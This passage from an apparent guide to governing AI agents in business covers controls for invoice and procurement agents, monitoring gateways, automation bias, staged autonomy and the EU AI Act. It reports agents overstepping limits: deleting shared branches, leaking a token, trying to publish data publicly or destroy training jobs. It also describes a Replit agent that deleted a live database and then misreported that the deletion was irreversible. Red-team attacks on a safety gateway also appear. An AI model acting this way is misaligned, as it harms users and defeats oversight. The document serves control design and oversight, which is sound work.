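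Blocking every dependent agent could also disrupt work unnecessarily. If the procurement agent starts misreading prices on Tuesday, the invoice agent can still pay invoices for orders placed before then. The company could hold payments only for later orders and have the enquiry agent pass questions about them to a clerk. To do this, the company needs to record which version of the procurement agent created each order.

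### How to test and record the risks

IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as individually. One useful way to do this is to introduce known errors into a test system and follow them through the process. The team could give the procurement agent 60 quotes with confusing prices, let the resulting orders reach the other agents, and count how many wrong payments would leave the company. If all 60 errors were stopped, the team could be reasonably confident that the process would miss no more than about 5% of similar errors.

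The team should also test the other mechanisms. It can send the enquiry agent a false change of bank details, have several agents make payments just below the limit, or delay a warning until the invoice agent is about to pay. It should repeat some tests with one agent switched off, to see whether the others stop or continue with missing information. Whenever the company changes the procurement agent, it also needs to run the invoice agent's tests, using orders the new version created.

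Each important link then needs its own entry in the risk register, with an owner responsible for the whole process. For example, if the head of finance owns the risk of overpayments and the head of purchasing owns the risk of wrong orders, somebody still has to own the risk that a wrong order leads to an overpayment.

Such an entry can change the company's estimate of its losses considerably. Suppose 0.2% of the facilities department's 11,000 yearly payments match an order with an inflated price. If the average overpayment is $800, the company overpays $17,600 a year on these 22 payments. It rarely notices the mistake because its records agree, so it recovers only 20% of the money and its expected loss is $14,080 a year. The invoice agent's own errors are more than twice as common, but the expected loss from them is only $8,800 a year because the company recovers 80% of the money.

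The predicted loss in the overpayments entry is already $20,320, including the German subsidiary. The new link raises the total to $34,400, above the $25,000 that the head of finance has accepted. If a check of each order against the supplier's quote caught four out of five wrong prices, the loss from the link would fall to $2,816 and the total to $23,136. This assumes that the check doesn't make the same mistakes as the procurement agent, so a clerk should still compare a sample of the orders with the quotes.

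## Which controls should be added, and when?

A company should add a control when the control prevents more loss than it costs, or when a risk could cause a loss the company couldn't absorb. A preventive control stops a failure before it does harm. For the lift contract, this could be a program that compares each new order with the supplier's quote. A detective control finds a failure that has already happened, for example by comparing a sample of past payments with the quotes. A corrective control limits or repairs the damage, as a procedure for reclaiming the extra $2,700 a quarter would. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends designing all three kinds for each significant risk.

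When one kind of control is weaker, the others have to do more to keep losses the same. Suppose an agent would make $100,000 of wrong payments a year without any controls. Preventive controls stop 90% of them, later checks find half of the rest, and the company recovers 80% of what it finds, so it loses $6,000. If the preventive controls stopped only 80%, the later checks would have to find seven-eighths of the rest, instead of half, to keep the loss at $6,000.

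### Nine controls for the invoice agent

Monitoring provides most of the detective controls. The first six controls below are mainly preventive and the last three corrective.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity | Nobody can tell whether the agent or a clerk made a payment | Creating and removing accounts | Staff use the agent's account, or the agent uses theirs |
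| Least privilege | The agent reads or changes something its task doesn't involve | Work waits while someone grants missing access | Permissions accumulate with each new task |
| Spending and rate limits | A mistake or fraud repeats many times | Large but correct batches have to wait | Several agents each stay under the limit |
| Gateway for tool calls | The agent requests a harmful action | Computing and short delays | The gateway misjudges what somebody authorised |
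| Separation of duties | One person or agent can complete a fraud alone | More handovers | The same administrator controls both sides |
| Approval checkpoint | The agent errs in a case that needs judgement | Clerks' time and late payments | Clerks approve without reading |
| Automatic halt | A failure continues after the first signs | Correct work stops too | Payments already in the queue still go out |
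| Rollback | An update causes new errors | Saved versions and practice | It can't recall money or emails |
| Manual fallback | Nobody can pay suppliers while the agent is off | Keeping enough trained clerks | Staff have forgotten the work |

Giving each agent its own identity comes first because several other controls depend on it. If the invoice agent logs in with the account of the clerk who set it up, the payment system can't apply a separate limit to the agent, and an administrator who disables the account to stop the agent also locks out the clerk. Least privilege means giving the agent's own account only the access its task needs. The invoice agent has to read suppliers' bank details but not edit them, so with read-only access it can't change them even if a forged invoice tells it to.

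A limit on the daily total sent to each receiving account can stop payments that a limit on single payments allows. In the earlier example, five $4,800 payments each stayed under the $5,000 limit. A daily limit of $10,000 per receiving account would stop the third payment, so the company would lose $9,600 instead of $24,000. The payment system has to count payments from all agents together, or three agents could each send $9,600 to the same account.

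A gateway is software between the agent and its tools that checks each request before the tool receives it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Anthropic's programming agent. The gateway allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project's folder without further review. A model reviews all other actions. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews it again with written reasoning.

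In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gateway detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

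The gateway receives the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. Those explanations, and any instructions hidden in an invoice, therefore can't influence its decisions. But without the invoice, the gateway can't check whether $3,600 is the right amount. The invoice company should use an ordinary program to check amounts and bank accounts against its records, and use a model only for questions about what somebody authorised.

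The order of the checks matters too. Marín and Chaudhary propose running checks in a series, where each can tighten an earlier decision but never relax it, so a model can't approve a $7,000 payment after an earlier check has applied the $5,000 limit.

Separation of duties also applies to the people who work with the agent. COSO recommends that whoever configures an AI system should not also approve its output. For example, an engineer who can raise the invoice agent's limit shouldn't be able to approve the payments that the higher limit allows. A small department may need to borrow a reviewer from another team.

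An automatic halt needs a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone watching. Claude Code stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session, and if no person is present, it shuts down. A halt also has to be fast, because when the invoice agent handles 110 invoices an hour, a halt that takes 20 minutes lets about 37 more through.

The company then needs another way to pay its suppliers. If a clerk needs four minutes for each invoice, 20,000 invoices a month take about 1,330 hours, the work of eight full-time clerks. Two clerks who still know the process could handle about 4,800 invoices, less than a quarter of the total. The company should decide in advance whom to pay first, such as freelancers and suppliers who charge for late payment.

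### An owner, a test and evidence

A rule in a policy document may have no effect on what the agent does. COSO asks for a named owner with the authority to make changes, a way to measure whether the control works, and records that an auditor can check. The head of accounts payable could own the rule that holds payments to a changed bank account. Each month, an engineer could submit ten test invoices with altered account numbers and count how many the system holds. The records would be the test results and, for every real hold, the name of the clerk who phoned the supplier and the outcome.

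COSO describes an agent similar to the invoice agent. It matches accounting entries and may post a match by itself only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a logged reason and a review of a sample of results afterwards. These steps guard against what COSO calls "threshold creep". For example, a manager with a full queue might lower the threshold from 95% to 93% in March and to 90% in June, and each change would look minor.

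The confidence threshold is only useful if the company has checked it against real results, because a model can assign 95% confidence to its matches and be right 80% of the time. To check it, the company has to count how many of several hundred past matches above the threshold were correct.

For controls over financial reporting, COSO also distinguishes between relying on an AI system and using it. If a manager approves an entry after seeing only the AI's match, the company is relying on the AI. The company then needs to keep the instructions, settings and model version, and explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions. If the manager repeats the match on all or some of the entries, COSO accepts lighter evidence. By this standard, an invoice clerk who reads only the agent's summary, even carefully, has not independently checked the agent's work.

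COSO derives this advice from its general framework, first published long before AI agents. The guidance doesn't measure whether companies that follow it lose less money. Its requirements are still useful because they reveal missing controls, including controls that have no test results and so might not be working at all.

### What companies added after failures

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent deleted every branch on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Nothing had checked whether such a vague request authorised the permanent deletion of shared work. In other cases, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and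 another tried to change the structure of a live database.

Anthropic tuned its gateway on cases like these. The gateway treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it. The invoice agent needs the same rule, so that "sort out the overdue suppliers" does not authorise it to release payments that a clerk has put on hold.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports three later actions that the gateway stopped inside the company:

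- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, the agent tried to end processes in about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- When a user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

All three were near misses, and they also suggest a weakness in the controls before the gateway. The agent presumably had enough access to destroy the training jobs, since its actions had to be stopped. A company whose gateway misses some dangerous actions should also remove access that the agent doesn't need.

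COSO describes an accounting failure as an illustration, without naming a company. A team used AI to record expected expenses each month, based on a supplier's past invoices. When the supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system didn't detect the change and left out the monthly expense. A detective control, the month-end comparison of expected and actual spending, found the gap, but it delayed the closing of the books and led to a correction the next month. The team then added checks earlier in the process: an alert for changes in billing patterns, a manager's review of the system's logic at every closing, and a threshold that triggers an immediate investigation.

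### Do people notice what they approve?

Companies often think of human approval as the first control to add, but people who see many correct suggestions tend to stop checking them. This excessive trust in a machine's output is called automation bias. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe to approve, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

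A controlled experiment provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a programming study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's gateway blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the gateway's block rate stayed the same.

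Adding the testers to the gateway would have made little difference. They refused only six commands that the gateway allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than a clerk responsible for real money. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the gateway and asks for more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

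Even so, the result is a warning for the German subsidiary. The expected yearly loss in its risk register, $11,520, is based on clerks catching 90% of errors. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, the loss would be about $99,500. The subsidiary makes 24,000 payments a year, or about 92 each working day, so a single clerk would pass the fiftieth approval soon after lunch. The register already includes planted errors as a warning indicator, and the share that clerks catch will show which rate is closer to the truth.

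People also remove controls that interrupt them too often. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. A company that counts its approval checkpoints without checking these settings will overestimate its protection.

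Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that as users gain experience, they shift from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of them, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. However, 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, which has little to do with safety. Watching also works better for code, which a programmer can usually restore, than for a payment that leaves within seconds.

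### Fewer checkpoints in better places

One response to these findings is to ask people less often, and about decisions they can judge. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single requests, so they evidently read plans more critically. This doesn't prove they would notice a dangerous plan, since many may reject plans only because they prefer another approach.

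Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the gateway. Users chose the mode themselves, so those who approved by hand may have had riskier tasks. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

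Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would remove most requests. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible. About half of the calls were in software engineering, and a model classified them, so the share may differ elsewhere. If it held for the company with 200 agents and 100,000 actions a day, people would still have to review 800 actions a day, which would take about 27 hours of work at two minutes each.

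Nearly every payment the invoice agent makes is hard to recover, so irreversibility hardly helps the company choose which payments to check. It needs other criteria, such as a large amount, a new supplier or an invoice without an order. Suppose these criteria select ten of the 92 German payments each day, and those ten account for 60% of the expected loss. If a clerk spends ten minutes on each and catches 80% of the errors, the checks take 100 minutes and prevent 48% of the expected loss. Confirming all 92 payments at two minutes each would take 184 minutes.

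| How the clerk reviews | Time a day | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 payments, as carelessly as the testers | 184 minutes at most | 14% |
| Ten selected payments, carefully | 100 minutes | 48% |
| All 92 payments, carefully | 184 minutes | 90% |

Fewer checkpoints are therefore better only if the clerks would otherwise catch less than about half of the loss. A company whose clerks actually catch 90% of the loss should think hard before reducing their checks.

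The design of the checkpoint also matters. A box that shows only "Approve $4,200 to Miller Plumbing?" gives a clerk almost nothing to check. The clerk needs to see the invoice, the order, the supplier's quote and the bank record side by side, along with the reason the payment needs attention. Clerks could also review a list of the day's planned payments each morning, with the most unusual ones at the top, which would be closer to judging a plan than to answering 92 separate questions.

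### Loosening control in stages

A company doesn't have to choose permanently between full review and none. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a company that treats acne through an app, announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the stages as the company described them:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
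|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not given |

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

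The first stage can rule out only frequent errors. By the 3/*n* rule used in the invoice agent's approval test, the error rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 cases without an error. If 10,000 patients later used the service, that could mean 300 wrong prescriptions. After 500 cases without an error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%, or 60 wrong prescriptions.

The agreement target is weaker than it looks. A system that agreed with the physicians in 95 of the first 100 cases would pass, although its true agreement rate could be as low as 90%. A system with a true rate of 93% would pass about three times in ten. The target also counts a harmless disagreement, such as a choice between two similar creams, the same as a dangerous one.

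Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, deals with this last problem by having reviewers score each disagreement for risk (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Its stages are also longer, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). Finding no errors in these stages would rule out error rates above 1.2% and 0.3%, respectively.

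The final stage depends on how quickly sampling can reveal a problem. If Nolla's AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 200 was wrong, a monthly sample of 100 would have a 39% chance of including a wrong one. Over three months, the chance of including at least one would rise to 78%. Reviewing every reported side effect should find some of the remaining errors sooner, but not a cream that doesn't work.

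Someone must also decide whether the evidence is good enough. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It also said it receives detailed monthly reports and can cancel the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The state has begun an independent review. A company that extends an agent's authority faces a similar conflict of interest if the team that built the agent also judges the results.

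The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla's acne service for 12 months and only as its proposal describes. Any change to the proposal needs written approval from all parties. With an expiry date, an agent loses its authority if nobody looks at the evidence, instead of keeping it by default.

The invoice company can adapt this approach for Germany, where clerks currently confirm every payment. In Utah's second stage, review follows the action. That suits an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, better than a bank transfer, because the company expects to lose 40% of each German overpayment. The company could instead keep all reviews before payment and review fewer payments at each stage. Clerks would first review every payment, then all those above $2,000 and a random fifth of the rest, and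 finally only the large payments and a small sample of the rest.

The company should define in advance the evidence each step requires. To show that the agent's error rate is below 0.5%, the clerks need to check about 600 payments and find no errors, or about 950 and find only one. They should count errors in the agent's proposed payments, because the final payments also reflect the clerks' corrections. The company should also define what sends the agent back a stage, such as two errors above $1,000 in a month. The count restarts with each new model version, because the earlier results came from a different system.

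### Choosing the next control

Marín and Chaudhary suggest asking which part of an agent's hidden risk a new control would reduce, and by how much. They distinguish drift, unfair treatment of particular groups, and harm that appears only in a series of actions. A second drift detector may add little, while a first check on series of payments may add a lot. A company can answer the question in dollars with the figures in its own risk register:

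yearly net saving = L × r − c

Here *L* is the expected yearly loss that remains from a risk, *r* is the share of that loss the new control would prevent, and *c* is the control's full yearly cost, including delays and false alarms.

The company's three remaining losses from overpayments are $8,800 in facilities, $11,520 in Germany and $14,080 from wrong purchase orders. The total of $34,400 is above the $25,000 that the head of finance accepts. The estimates for the candidate controls below are based on three assumptions: a clerk costs $40 an hour, checking a payment takes a clerk two minutes, and the largest tenth of the payments, those above $2,000, accounts for half of the loss in facilities.

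| Possible control | Loss prevented | Yearly cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program compares every order with the supplier's quote and catches 80% of wrong prices | $11,264 | $4,000 | $7,264 |
| A clerk approves facilities payments above $2,000 and catches 90% of errors | $3,960 | $1,467 | $2,493 |
| A clerk approves every facilities payment and catches 90% of errors | $7,920 | $14,667 | −$6,747 |
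| A second clerk confirms every German payment and catches 40% of what the first missed | $4,608 | $32,000 | −$27,392 |

The company should start with the program that checks quotes, which has the largest net saving and is enough to bring the total below the accepted limit. The checkpoint for large facilities payments is also worth adding and reduces the total to $19,176. The company then has to recalculate, because each new control leaves less for the next one to prevent. For example, if the clerks at the new checkpoint also looked at the quotes, they would find some of the same errors as the program.

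The estimates don't have to be exact. If the program caught only half of the wrong prices, it would still save $3,040 more than it costs. The total would then be $27,360, so the company would need the second control to get below its limit.

As with the payroll leak, expected loss is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a criminal takes over the agent and sends 50 payments of $4,800 to one account in a day. The expected loss is $2,400 a year, but one such attack would lose the company $240,000. The daily limit of $10,000 for each account would reduce that loss to $9,600. A company that couldn't absorb a $240,000 loss should add this limit before any of the controls in the table, even if it costs more than $2,400 a year.

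If the total stays above the limit and no affordable control would reduce it enough, the company can take work away from the agent. It can also accept a higher loss if the person responsible records the decision.

A company should add the necessary controls before it gives an agent a new permission or puts it to work in another department. After an incident, it may need an expensive temporary control at once, such as having a clerk approve every payment, while engineers build a cheaper one. The temporary control should have an end date. Without one, it may stay for years because nobody remembers why it was added.

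### Testing and removing controls

A control that never finds anything may be unnecessary, but it may also be broken. If a duplicate check hasn't stopped a payment in six months, suppliers may have become more careful, or a software update may have disconnected the check. Planting a duplicate can show in a few minutes whether the check still works.

Changes to a control need testing as much as changes to an agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's gateway with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened the gateway against some of them. On other attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all of the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The change was worthwhile, but testing only the old weaknesses wouldn't have revealed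 the new ones.

The number of separate scenarios in a test matters more than the number of attempts. Anthropic also commissioned a test of whether hidden instructions could hijack three of its models, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would rule out success rates above about 0.4%. But the test repeated 72 scenarios ten times for each model, so about 4% is a more realistic limit for a new type of attack.

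Companies need to rehearse halts and fallbacks. On a quiet morning, the invoice company could revoke the agent's access, measure how long the agent takes to stop, count the payments that still go out, and have clerks process 100 invoices by hand. If each invoice takes the clerks seven minutes instead of the expected four, the fallback will cover far fewer suppliers than planned.

Controls also have to remain worth their cost. Confirming every German payment costs $32,000 a year and currently prevents $103,680 of losses. The check stops being worthwhile once the agent's own error rate falls below about 0.46%. If better instructions cut the rate to 0.3%, for example, the check would cost $32,000 a year to prevent about $20,700 of losses.

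The company still couldn't simply remove the control, because the German loss would rise to $23,040 and the total loss to about $30,700, above the accepted limit. Instead, clerks could confirm only the largest tenth of the payments. If these account for half of the loss, as they do in facilities, confirming them would cost $3,200 and reduce the total loss to about $20,300.

Before it removes a control, the company should check what the control caught in the past year that nothing else would have. It can then remove the control for a random group of low-risk suppliers and compare the results over a few months. The register should record what would lead the company to restore the control. COSO recommends expiry dates for suppression rules, which silence a certain kind of alert. Expiry dates also suit any exception to a control, because an exception for one trusted supplier can become dangerous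 if a criminal breaks into that supplier's email.

Anthropic's change to Claude Code shows how a company can replace a control that people have stopped using properly. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most plans no longer asked users to approve each action, unless they had chosen that setting. Anthropic had first compared the gateway with the human reviewers it would replace, and it kept manual approval as the fallback when the gateway blocks too many actions. It also gave Enterprise customers more time to review the change before it became their default.

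## Who is responsible, and what do laws and regulators require?

If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the company loses the money, whether the fault lay in the model, the database or a clerk's approval. It may recover some of the loss from the vendor, but it can't hand oversight over to them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement of the IMDA framework, emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. The company has to divide oversight among several people, because no one person can see and change every part of an agent. Laws and regulators determine only some of this division, and very little of it for an agent that pays invoices.

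### Who can see and change what

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner (the head of finance) | Correct prices, suppliers' complaints, losses | The agent's task, its payment limit, the number of clerks | Decide how much loss is acceptable |
| Platform team | Traces, versions and tool errors for all agents | Instructions, connections, access | Test updates, watch the agents and stop them if necessary |
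| Risk and compliance | The risk register, incident reports, legal duties | The company's minimum rules | Challenge the owner's estimates |
| Internal audit | Any record it asks for, usually afterwards | Nothing in the agent | Check that the others do what they say they do |
| Vendor | Changes to the model, and faults that affect many customers | The model and the servers that run it | Report changes and repair faults |

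Suppose a new model version stops taking the 2% discount that some suppliers offer for early payment. Every payment still matches its order, so the platform team sees nothing wrong in the traces. The vendor knows it changed the model but doesn't know what these suppliers offer. Only someone in finance is likely to notice that the discounts are gone. If those suppliers bill $300,000 a month, the company loses $6,000 a month until finance and the platform team compare what they know.

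Different people should decide when to stop an agent and when to restart it. The engineer on duty should be able to stop the invoice agent at night without asking anyone, because an unnecessary halt usually only delays some payments. The head of finance should decide when it restarts, because finance bears the loss if the fault is still there.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, says that people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to bring about changes. A compliance officer whose bonus depends on the head of finance might have the expertise but lack the independence and standing.

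The same guidance says that internal audit would evaluate whether the work of developing or validating a model is rigorous, but would generally not repeat it. At the invoice company, instead of rechecking the payments, an auditor might pick 20 of the 200 in the monthly sample and look for evidence that a clerk compared each one with the order. The auditor might then check whether staff answered last quarter's alerts within the time the company had set.

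### A central team or separate owners?

A company with 200 agents can give one central team responsibility for all of them, or let each function run its own.

The main argument for a central team is that it can build a control once and apply it everywhere. The consultancy Bain argues that documents and committee meetings don't scale to hundreds of agents, and that companies should build controls into the software platform on which the agents run. The platform can enforce a rule on every action, whereas a policy document works only when somebody remembers it. Bain cites a 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions, and then wrongly told the developer that the deletion couldn't be undone. A platform that refused all changes during the freeze would have prevented the deletion, though a single department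 could also have set up that block.

A central team can also combine evidence from several agents. Staff need about ten weeks to recheck the 480 invoices required to detect a three-point fall in the invoice agent's accuracy. If 20 agents share a model and staff recheck 50 cases a week for each, the team has 1,000 rechecked cases after one week. Combining cases helps only with faults that affect most of the agents, but a bad model version could well cause such a fault.

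However, a central team can become a bottleneck. If each of the 200 agents changes every four weeks, the team receives 50 updates a week. A team that can review only 20 a week would have a backlog of 390 after three months, and departments would start to look for ways around it. Approving routine updates in advance shortens the queue, but the central team still lacks knowledge of each department's work. For example, an engineer who has never worked in accounts may not know that a pro forma invoice isn't a bill.

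When each function owns its agents, the people who know the work and bear the losses make the decisions. But a company with ten functions then tends to end up with ten ways of keeping logs and no complete list of agents that can make payments. Failures that cross functions, such as the overpayment for the lift contract, may have no owner.

In a mixed arrangement, the central team runs the shared controls and the functions own the results:

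| Matter | Central platform team | Business function |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Issues an identity to each agent and blocks agents without one | Names the person responsible |
| Traces | Stores them in one format | Rechecks a sample, because it knows the right answers |
| Limits | Sets a company-wide maximum | May set a lower limit but not a higher one |
| Updates | Runs the tests | Decides which errors are unacceptable |
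| Work that crosses functions | Maps the connections | One named owner accepts the risk of the whole process |

Bain similarly recommends one central registry that covers pilots as well as live agents and records each agent's owner, permissions, level of autonomy and permitted models. It also describes fast-moving companies that put a risk specialist in each priority team and involve the central risk function early, to set minimum standards rather than to approve or veto the finished product.

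The mixed arrangement seems the most sensible for a company with many agents, but the case for it rests on reasoning and advisers' experience. Bain, BCG, Deloitte and EY sell consulting, and Microsoft sells a platform for agents. Bain's brief doesn't compare failure rates at companies with central and separate ownership. A company with three agents in one department may need only an owner, an engineer and a shared list.

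Bain also notes that the large platforms now include identity, registries, gateways and monitoring, so most companies will choose a platform rather than build one. This saves work, but a company that buys its agents and all its controls from one vendor could lose both in the same outage. The invoice company should therefore keep at least its payment limits in the payment system, and make sure finance can block the agent's account there.

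### What to obtain from the vendor

A deployer can't see inside the vendor's systems, so it needs the vendor to promise to share certain information. The figures below are suggestions based on the invoice agent, not industry standards.

| Term | What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 90 days before the vendor retires a model, and notice before any change to a dated version | The company's migration plan takes 49 days, and most of its agents may need to move at once |
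| Time to test | At least 60 days in which both the old and the new version are available | The team has to compare them on the same invoices over the same weeks |
| Logs | The exact model version with every response, and records the company can export | An engineer can find the day on which behaviour changed |
| Incident reports | A first notice within two working days of a confirmed fault, then the dates and the requests affected | Finance can recheck the payments from that period |
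| Exit | Continued service during a move to another vendor, and the return of the company's data | The company may have to leave at short notice |

The contract should carefully define what counts as a change. The faults that degraded Claude in August 2025 came from servers and settings, and after faults like these a vendor could argue that it hadn't changed the model. A good definition would list the model's weights, the vendor's own instructions, safety filters, tool descriptions and the settings that affect how the model chooses its words. The vendor will probably refuse to announce every server repair, but it may agree to announce anything that made its own test results worse.

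A deployer that buys its agent from another firm may get too little notice to migrate in time. Suppose the invoice company buys a finished agent from a software firm, which uses another company's model. The model developer gives the software firm 60 days' notice, but the firm spends 30 days adapting its product before telling its customers. The invoice company then has 30 days for a migration that takes 49. Its contract with the software firm should set the minimum notice that the firm's customers receive.

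Compensation from a vendor is a weak substitute for preventing an attack. If a contract caps the vendor's liability at the past year's fees of $30,000, and an attack on the agent costs the company $240,000, the company bears at least $210,000 of the loss. To recover the rest, it would have to show that the vendor was at fault, which is difficult without logs.

A small customer usually has to accept standard terms. It can still choose a vendor that offers dated versions and publishes retirement dates, save its own traces, and run its own test invoices every week. It should also make sure the vendor's notices reach the platform team, because a retirement notice that sits in a purchasing manager's mailbox for 20 days leaves the team 20 fewer days to prepare.

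### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates legal duties that continue after launch, but most of them apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI used for recruitment, for decisions about people's credit or as a safety part in certain regulated products. The Act applies to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider is usually the vendor, but a company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so it can cover an American parent company.

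An agent that matches invoices with orders and pays suppliers is unlikely to be high-risk. It could become high-risk if marketing used it to rank freelancers by their past work and decide who gets the next job, because that might fall under the rules on employment. An AI tool that evaluates the clerks from their approval records might also fall under those rules, even though the company introduced it as a safety measure.

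Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Deployers must also report serious incidents and tell their workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace.

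Deployers also have to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. The invoice company would need to keep them longer for its own use. If it discovers in December that it overpaid a supplier in March, logs kept for only six months will no longer include the payment.

Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for monitoring the system after it goes on sale. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, partly from deployers, and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The two articles depend on each other because a provider needs its customers' records to learn about failures, including faults in its model that customers can't repair themselves.

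A substantial modification is a change made after launch that the provider did not plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Suppose the human resources department buys an agent that sorts job applications:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the agent each quarter, as its original assessment described | Not a substantial modification |
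| A manager corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions | Not one, because neither compliance nor purpose changes |
| The company retrains the agent on its own past hiring decisions | Probably one, if the assessment didn't foresee this and the agent becomes less accurate or more biased |
| The company uses the agent to decide whom to dismiss | Probably one, because the purpose is new |

The classification matters because it can move responsibility from the vendor to the deployer. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers take on a provider's obligations if they substantially modify a system, sell it under their own brand or repurpose it for a high-risk use. Even a quick retraining of the human resources department's agent could mean that the company needs technical documentation, a conformity assessment and its own monitoring plan. The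 platform team should therefore ask compliance before it changes a high-risk agent's weights or purpose.

Companies now have more time to prepare. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties, days before they would have applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

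- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 72 is in a different chapter from most of these duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should start to matter on the same dates.

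A high-risk system already in use before these rules start to apply to its category generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A recruitment agent that a private company launches in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules until an update in 2028 significantly changes its design. This gives companies a reason to delay updates, including ones that would make the agent safer.

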